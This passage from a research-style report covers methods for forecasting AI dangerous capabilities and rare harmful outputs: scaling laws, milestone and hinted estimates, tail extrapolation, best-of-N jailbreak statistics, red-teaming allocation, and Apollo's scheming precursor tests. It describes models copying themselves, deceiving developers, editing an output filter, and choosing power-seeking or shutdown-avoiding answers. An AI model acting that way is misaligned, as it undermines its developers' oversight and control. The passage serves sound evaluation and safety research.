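For software, the forecast for the best agents was a little too high. A curve of this shape that rises from 62.2% at the start of 2025 to 87% at the end would pass about 77% at midyear, close to the best score of 74.5% that AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives for that point. By the end of the year, progress had fallen behind the forecast. Participants in a separate forecasting survey expected 88%, almost the same as the formula, and were also too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* still describes the survey's median forecast for this benchmark as fairly close.

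The survey's median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, so the formula's 66% was also too low unless that median was below 46%. Epoch AI suggests the survey erred because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend but warned that their estimates might still be too low. The gap between their simple and best agents was 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, and they attributed the smaller gap to how little effort had gone into building Cybench agents. Their method also did not account for reasoning models. Cybench is closer to a dangerous capability than SWE-bench Verified is, and an evaluator who used the Cybench forecast to schedule hacking tests would probably have started them late.

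### Whether the components measure capabilities

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) objects that the components behind these forecasts may not measure capabilities. Construct validity, a term from psychology, means that a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. If several benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in history or geography. When scores on every benchmark correlate with scores on every other, the data provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

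Kearns argues that the first principal component is mostly a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. A small model with extra training in virology would have a low general score, so a formula that relied on general scores would predict a poor result on a virology test, even if the training had made the model good at virology.

To separate size from ability, Kearns built a model in which size influences several underlying abilities, which produce the benchmark scores with some measurement error. Kearns fitted it to scores on 19 groups of reasoning problems. A standard factor model of the same scores had one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

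The evidence that the new model predicts better than principal components is weak. Kearns left out each group of problems in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The new model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 groups. Its average squared error, on the log-odds scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the difference came from a single group, on working out when events happened.

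The same comparison indicates that the principal components contain information about more than model size, perhaps about the amount or quality of training data. Predictions from the number of parameters alone had an average squared error of 3.56, more than twice that of predictions from the principal components. The virology example remains a problem, because none of the benchmarks used as inputs would reveal that kind of specialised training.

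### Drift between model generations

A formula can also go out of date as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured this drift on a public leaderboard with thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute do not exceed. They fitted this boundary to data from one period and checked it against the next, using four periods up to March 2025.

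On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. That margin allows the share above the boundary to double from 2% to 4%, and those models matter most for a safety test. Newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected on difficult maths problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. The maths boundary kept rising, so an old formula would underestimate what a new model could do with the same compute.

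The researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so their results show how quickly a formula becomes outdated but not whether it holds for larger models. Observational scaling laws are partly protected from this problem because they use a new model's benchmark scores instead of its compute. But the link between easy benchmarks and harder tasks could also change, for example if developers began to train specifically for agent work.

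### Estimating very low success rates from milestones

All these methods need at least a few successes to fit a curve. If every available model scores zero on a dangerous task, the next model might also fail, or it might be the first on the steep part of the curve. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate a success rate too low to measure directly.

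In the milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each one, with the earlier stages already completed. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the rates for the stages:

*P*(task) = *P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × *P*(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁).

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its chance of completing the task is one in 10,000. Observing one complete success would take 10,000 attempts on average, while 100 attempts at each milestone would give about ten successes per milestone.

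The method can produce a low estimate even when the agent never succeeds. One of the tasks was to implement a research paper, and two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of the task's four milestones. From these 40 failures, the DeepMind researchers calculated that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below one in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. Reaching similar confidence by running the whole task would require about 10,000 failures in a row.

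An agent is more likely to succeed if it can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the same record would permit if the total chance of success had to stay below 1%. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, the paper's formula permits 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is ten.

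The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs only four in total. An agent that can save its files and resume work would often keep its progress. If the chance of passing each milestone is 8.8%, which is consistent with the record at that confidence, the chance of four successes in ten tries is almost 1%. These limits also assume that nothing the agent does or learns raises its chance of passing a milestone above the rate measured in the test.

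### How the milestone estimates compared with real success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, so that the true success rates could be measured. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running code and solving logic or maths problems. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o, running each full task and each milestone 100 times.

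When a complete run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the estimates agreed well with the measured success rates, and only one of the ten tasks fell outside its 97.5% interval. When any run that ended with the right answer counted as successful, seven tasks fell outside their intervals, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the success rates.

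The agents had found ways to complete the tasks without following the expected milestones. If an agent completes a task 1% of the time through the milestones and 4% of the time in some other way, a perfect measurement of the milestones gives 1% when the true rate is 5%. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depended on each other, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger errors on complex work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can start in many places.

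The other proposal, expert best-of-N, does not require milestones. At each step the agent produces several possible actions, a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert takes the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position *i*, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

1/(*i* × (*i* + 1)).

Choosing the first action multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and choosing the third multiplies it by 1/12. These factors add up to 1 over all positions, as probabilities should, but they don't depend on how good the agent's actions are. Suppose an agent needs ten steps and almost any action would help at each of them. The expert would accept the first suggestion every time, and the estimated success rate would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, even though the agent almost always succeeds.

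Højmark and colleagues describe this as importance sampling with the wrong weights. In their experiments, the expert method's estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates. An evaluator who used either method to decide which dangerous tasks were still well beyond a model's abilities would tend to skip too many tests.

### Giving weak models hints

Even an accurate estimate for today's models would not show how quickly a capability will improve. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improves predictably with compute, but lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on a task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, proposes making the task easier in small steps until weak models begin to succeed. It introduces a hint level *H*, where *H* = 0 is the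 original benchmark and the model gets more help at higher values.

They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a correct worked solution in the prompt. At *H* = 0.4, the model sees the first 40% of the solution and has to finish it. The researchers removed the final answer from the text.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. At *H* = 0.4, it hides 60% of them.
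- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each word. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method adds *H* times the teacher's score to the weaker model's own score. As *H* grows, the teacher increasingly determines the answer.

More help raised accuracy smoothly, even for models that scored near zero without hints, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. A larger hint also had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both:

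accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)).

Here *C* is the logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters where compute is unknown. *A* is the highest accuracy the curve approaches and *L* is the lowest. *F* is a floor that keeps the prediction flat until the curve rises above it. A tenfold increase in scale has the same effect on the curve as raising the hint level by *β*₁/*β*₂. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, the evaluator fits the formula to small models' scores at all hint levels and then sets *H* to zero.

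An invented example shows how this recovers a trend that isn't visible in the original scores. Let *A* be 1 and both *L* and *F* be 0. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success, and a full unit of hint adds 5.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy at *H* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.09% | 7.6% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 27% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 97% |

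An evaluator with only the two smaller models would see almost nothing in the middle column. They could still estimate the effect of compute from the last column, where the increase from 7.6% to 27% is 1.5 in log-odds, and the effect of the hint by testing the same models at other hint levels. Removing the hint from the 10²⁰ model subtracts 4.5 from its log-odds, and multiplying its compute by 1,000 adds 4.5 back, so the formula predicts 27% for the large model without hints.

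The prediction assumes that a given increase in compute raises the log-odds of success by the same amount at every hint level, including no hint. Evaluators cannot check this at the lowest hint levels, where weak models hardly ever succeed. In the Stanford data, the assumption was a good approximation for logit mixing but less accurate for some combinations of model family and hint.

### The GSM8K forecast and the other tests

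The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with one recipe at scales from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The benchmark was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%, while those below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. The teacher for logit mixing was Llama 3.1 8B with the worked solution in its prompt.

The forecast with hints was within 3 points of the largest model's true score, even though it was fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, which had at most a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced its error only to 12 points. Across nine sets of training models, forecasts with hints had an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from extrapolating from models with 0.03%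 of the target's compute.

This accuracy required training most of the small models three times with different random starting points and averaging their scores. With the original single run at each scale, the average error was 10.2 points. The extra training costs a developer little compared with training the final model.

For other model families, the researchers made one forecast using truncation and another using masking, then averaged the two. They tested versions of Qwen and Gemma on the maths competition AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam. Across all families and benchmarks in the study, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In 17 of 19 comparisons, the averaged forecast for the largest model was more accurate than the standard one.

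The standard law was sometimes easy to beat. When fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models with scores near zero, it predicted almost 100% for the largest version, which scored 12%. The hinted law, fitted to the same two models, missed by 3 points. But the hinted law also did better than two stronger alternatives: giving models many attempts at each problem, and using a crude hint that supplied the right answer some of the time.

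Averaging truncation and masking worked partly because their errors had opposite signs. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, forecasts were substantially too low with masking and substantially too high with truncation. The errors may not cancel on another task.

Hints can also help an evaluator choose which of several weak models to test thoroughly. The researchers took groups of seven models with almost equal scores, all below 1% on AIME and between 1.7% and 3% on Humanity's Last Exam. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five or six attempts without hints. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, ranking the models by average success gave an almost unrelated order to ranking them by whether they solved a problem at least once in 50 attempts. For a dangerous task, the second ranking may matter more, because an attacker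 can keep trying.

### Using hints for dangerous capabilities

Nobody has yet shown that hinted scaling laws work for dangerous capabilities. The published tests used only questions that the model answered in one turn. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest continuing from partway through a recorded successful attempt. This would be valuable for tests such as AISI's simulated network attacks, which van Adrichem and colleagues estimate cost $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt with a frontier model. But such a hint resembles a prepared milestone, and the forecast could again be too low if the agent would have taken another route.

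Truncation and masking need a correct solution to every problem. For a dangerous task that no model can complete, human experts would have to write the solution, and a full solution to a biological weapons task would itself be hazardous. Logit mixing needs a teacher model that is much better at the task than the models under test. In the version tested, the teacher must also divide text into the same tokens as those models. When the researchers had no suitable outside teacher, they used a model from the same family with the solution in its prompt, and the forecasts were poor.

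Models also have to be able to use the hints. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% with truncation, even when they saw the entire worked solution except the final answer. On a harder task, the weakest models might gain nothing from any hint in the prompt, and the evaluator would again have no trend to extrapolate.

A forecast error of a few percentage points matters little to a developer who wants to know whether a model will score 10% or 30%, but it matters a lot when a success rate of 1% is already dangerous. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the Delphi experiment, the lowest score the formula could predict was 2.5%, slightly above the actual score of every model below 10²² FLOPs. The fitted curve therefore could not distinguish a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts from one that succeeds once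 in 50.

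## Forecasting rare harmful outputs and directing red-teaming

A model that passes its tests can still fail after release, because users send far more queries than testers do. If one query in a million produces a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a method for forecasting such failures from small test sets. The method extrapolates to more queries sent to the same model, rather than to a larger model as scaling laws do.

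### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.3%. A tester who sampled only one answer would almost certainly have recorded a refusal.

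The method forecasts three measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where the *p*s are the elicitation probabilities.

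These measures can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extrapolating the tail

Much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a small test set is unlikely to contain them. Let *p*ₙ be the threshold such that only one query in *n* has a higher elicitation probability. This is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query in *n*. A test set of 1,000 queries gives estimates of *p*₁₀₀ and *p*₁₀₀₀, but the developer needs *p*ₙ for a much larger *n*.

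Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the chance of exceeding *x* is

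1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. For large *x*, the inner exponential is a small number *ε*, and 1 − e^(−*ε*) is then almost equal to *ε*. The upper tail of the individual scores has the same form with a different *μ*, so the share of queries that score above *x* is

*S*(*x*) ≈ e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*), or ln *S*(*x*) ≈ −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*.

This is a straight line in *x*. One query in *n* scores above *ψ*ₙ by definition, so *S*(*ψ*ₙ) = 1/*n*. Substituting this gives

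*ψ*ₙ ≈ *μ* + *β* ln *n*.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln *p*ₙ ≈ e^(−*μ*) × *n*^(−*β*).

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithm falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of one third, and the law predicts the same reduction at each further step:

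| Queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

By the same line, the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above 10%, would be about one in 2.6 million. The probability itself rose 100-fold from the first row to the second, so extrapolating it directly would have given 100% for the worst query in 100,000.

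Small errors in the test results cause larger errors in forecasts for larger numbers of queries. If the testers had estimated a probability of one in 20,000 for the worst query in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They randomly drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then measured the responses of two Claude models and their base versions. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model.

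They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Ordinary queries largely determine the curve's shape, so it can fit them well and still be badly wrong about the extremes. The table converts the average errors into factors, so a value of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Measure | Tail extrapolation | Log-normal baseline |
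|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast risk for 90,000, and report that 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The share is 72% in their detailed results for worst-query risk, which include smaller test sets. If that share and the average error in the table cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 1,000.

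The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for an unbiased method. But the worst of *n* random queries exceeds *p*ₙ 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of *p*ₙ would be too low that often. Compared with 63%, the tail method's 34% shows that it clearly tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error when deciding whether to skip a test.

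A useful answer could take many forms, so the probability of one sentence is a weak substitute for the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst test query was the worst overall. In some cases, the worst elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment. The method forecast a value above 50% in three quarters of those cases.

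The method also worked to some extent for propensities. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for uses such as sales or medical advice, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

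### When users adapt

The test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same collection, so only their number changed. But a developer has to forecast queries that people have not written yet. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and people may start using it in new settings.

Suppose the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is 1.7%, as in the example above. After release, some users find a wording that produces a harmful answer 20% of the time, and one in 10,000 queries uses it. About ten of every 100,000 queries will then use this wording, with an 89% chance of at least one harmful answer. A test set collected before the discovery would contain no such queries. Even a random sample of 1,000 queries taken afterwards would have a 90% chance of containing none.

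This can happen even when users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions 25 times each without attempting an attack. For one question, the most effective rewording raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues' reweighting method makes it practical to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They also used it to forecast the worst-query risk. Estimates from 30% of the reworded queries accurately predicted the risk among the other 70%. But they split the queries at random, so nearly every question had rewordings in both groups. Predicting the risk for questions on new subjects would be a harder test.

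Forecasts are also less certain when they extrapolate beyond the range that has been tested. The experiments by Jones and colleagues covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They propose repeating the forecasts during deployment as new queries arrive. This would help a developer respond to gradual changes, but the developer would still need to test before release if a single harmful answer would be too many.

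### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try the same harmful request many times, and the average success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict how much repetition will help. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gave a single attempt a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse. If every request had that chance on every independent attempt, 95% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts. But the average would also be 2.9% if that share of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, in which case repetition would add nothing.

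In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how success rates vary between requests. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have still failed after *N* attempts is then roughly proportional to *N*^(−*α*), where *α* is estimated from the test results. If 60% of requests have still failed after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, about 30% will still have failed after 1,000.

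Feng and colleagues' best method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so an evaluator who used first-attempt results to choose which attack to study further could pick the wrong one. They warn that the forecast may change if the requests do. Biroli (2026) adds in *Escaping Alignment* that success does not follow a fixed power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

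### Probabilities too small to sample

Some failures are so rare that testers may never find an input that triggers them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in small models with one, two or four layers. They made the models' outputs deterministic and asked how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

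One approach, importance sampling, here relied on a search for inputs that favour the target token. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would combine to produce the target token, so it does not need to find a triggering input. The better of its two versions splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial cases.

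Suppose a failure requires both parts of a run to be unusual, and each part is unusual in one run out of 10,000. The 65,536 runs would contain about six or seven unusual examples of each part, but probably no run in which both are unusual. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 failures in 4.3 billion cases, or one in 100 million, which is correct if the two parts are independent. If they always became unusual together, the true rate would be one in 10,000, and the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

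In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But importance sampling, like red-teaming, depends on successfully searching for inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code that looks random. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

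Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that the search often fails for the rarest tokens, and the estimate is then zero. The scoring rule Wu and Hilton used gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, but it is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally know.

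Parulekar and Liu proposed a rule that remains finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also developed an estimator that approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, this estimator beat Wu and Hilton's pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether to skip a dangerous-capability test would want the heavier penalty on underestimates.

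Neither study is close to a practical safety test. The models were tiny, the outputs were single tokens, and the inputs were mostly strings of unrelated tokens. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and for an agent it may also depend on how people and other software respond.

### Dividing computing between automated red-teamers

Forecasts can also help a developer decide which model should write the red-teaming queries. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much. On a fixed budget, the developer might afford 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. The goal is to find the single query with the highest elicitation probability.

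The researchers took between 100 and 1,000 test queries from each model, fitted a line to each set, and extended the lines to the number of queries the budget allowed. In one case, Sonnet's queries were more effective and its worst-query risk rose faster, but the researchers correctly forecast that Haiku would be the better choice because it could write ten times as many queries.

Across 223 combinations of budget, cost and test size, the forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in most combinations would have been right 54% of the time, so the forecasts added about 20 correct choices. Many of the mistakes were harmless because the two models would have done almost equally well. When the true elicitation probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

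This is a modest gain, measured in correct choices rather than additional failures found. The budget also appears to exclude the test queries. If Sonnet costs ten times as much as Haiku, 1,000 test queries to each cost as much as 11,000 Haiku queries, more than a fifth of a 50,000-query budget. The forecasts were also slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. This may have favoured Haiku, whose forecasts extrapolated further.

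### Directing human red-teamers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests how people and programs might divide the work. Automated attacks had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the study's challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. But the study only compared the two approaches, so it doesn't show whether people find more after seeing automated results.

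*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from observing 11 industry practitioners as they worked with an AI system that suggested changes to their test queries. The participants first worked by hand, then used a program that varied queries by type of risk and style of attack, and finally used one that rewrote queries from the viewpoint of a character they had invented. All of them said the last program took their queries in directions they would not have considered, and several went on to develop ideas that were not in the suggestions.

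Participants who kept editing the rewritten queries had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). These figures are rough because there were only 11 participants. Everyone also completed the sessions in the same order, so practice may explain part of any improvement over working by hand. The program proposed attacks, which is different from predicting where the most serious failures are, and Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the failures people found with it were more serious.

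Red-teamers may not use such predictions even when they have them. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that 11 of the 15 red-teamers interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Red-teaming also often took place just before release, which leaves little time to follow up on a forecast.

The opposite danger is that people will rely on the predictions too much and stop exploring. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation could restrict the development of human expertise and should complement people's judgment. A list of predicted failures would work much like a set of instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how instructions affect results. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to name three kinds of harm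 at three levels of detail, and had an AI attacker follow each version against five models.

More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. For harms to people's autonomy, the share of successful attacks fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific. Instructions that included examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), although other differences between the original instructions could explain this.

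Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of a successful attack by a typical factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under test (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in an area partly reflects the instructions, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that no one was told to look for. They measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failures the attacks exposed. Their attackers were also AI models, and people might follow a narrow instruction more or less closely.

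Large public contests make red-teaming less dependent on any one person's ideas. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 1,179 of the participants got past a model's safeguards at least once. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to test new models, but these tests may miss kinds of attack that no contestant tried.

To find out whether a predictor helps, researchers could randomly assign red-teamers to work with or without its list of areas to test, give both groups equal time, and have independent judges rate the severity of each distinct failure. They would need to count failures outside the listed areas separately, because red-teamers with the list could find more failures in total but fewer outside those areas.

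A team that already uses a list can reserve some of its time for unguided exploration, much as defensive sampling reserves some trials for random cases. If unguided exploration finds an unlisted failure once every 20 hours on average, a team that reserves 20 of its 100 hours for it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The team would find none of these failures if it spent all 100 hours on the listed areas.

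## Early-warning tests checked against later results: scheming and biology

With a precursor evaluation, evaluators postpone the expensive full test until a model shows a simpler skill. This is safe only if models always gain that skill before the dangerous capability and the precursor test is no harder to pass than the full test. Evaluators can check both assumptions once they have results from the full test.

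### Apollo's tests for scheming

Scheming means that an AI system secretly works towards goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, compares two generations of its scheming tests in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). It built the precursor tests in May 2024 and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself.

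Some of the precursor tests required a model to reason about itself. In one, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter blocked the word. The model had to notice that something was changing its output, then edit the filter. Other tests required the model to keep track of what someone else knew. For example, a user wanted supplies for a party that would reveal a baby's sex, but didn't want to find out beforehand. The model had to read the doctor's email, order the right items, and delete the messages that would spoil the surprise.

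In the scheming tests, the model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The evaluators record whether the model deceives or undermines those people to pursue its goal, for instance by copying itself to another computer.

Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with different numbers of hints. In the easy version of the email task, the prompt says that a filter exists and which file controls it. The medium version suggests trying to write the word and looking for whatever blocks it, and the hard version has no hint. The hard scheming tests still gave the model some help, since their prompts told it to achieve its goal at all costs.

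The researchers ran each of 22 models 100 times on each test, which is enough to measure a model's success rate fairly well. For example, a model that fails all 100 runs probably succeeds less than 3% of the time. So if the precursors predicted poorly, random variation between runs was unlikely to be the main reason.

### How well the precursors predicted scheming

The researchers first compared the precursor and scheming scores with a published index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors, which was statistically significant, and 0.412 for scheming, which was not. With only 22 models, the true correlation for scheming could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

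General capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only 17% of the variation in scheming scores (the squares of the correlations). If general capability were the only link between precursor and scheming scores, their correlation would be about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412), and the precursors would explain 11% of the variation in scheming. To be useful, the precursors would have to measure something specific to scheming that a general benchmark does not.

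Apollo Research then looked for thresholds that could serve as an alarm. At each difficulty level, it combined ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds. A pair produces a miss if a model stays below the precursor threshold but exceeds the scheming one. It produces a false alarm if the model exceeds only the precursor threshold.

Many threshold pairs produced misses even when the threshold was the same for the precursor skills and for scheming, as did many with a higher threshold for the precursors. If the precursor skills come first, a model should score at least as high on them as on scheming, so equal thresholds should produce no misses. Some pairs had low miss rates, but often only because the condition was almost trivially easy to meet, as when the scheming threshold was 0.85. The researchers judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

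A straight-line formula also predicted the scheming scores themselves poorly. The easy precursors predicted the easy scheming tests with some success, but the hard precursors were uninformative or misleading. Even the success with the easy tests benefited from hindsight, because an evaluator in 2024 would not have known which scheming tests the precursors would predict best.

### Why the hard versions misled

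The researchers' main explanation is that the hard precursors often depended on one unexpected insight. Software does not normally alter what a model writes, so even very capable models often failed to check whether it had, and scored zero.

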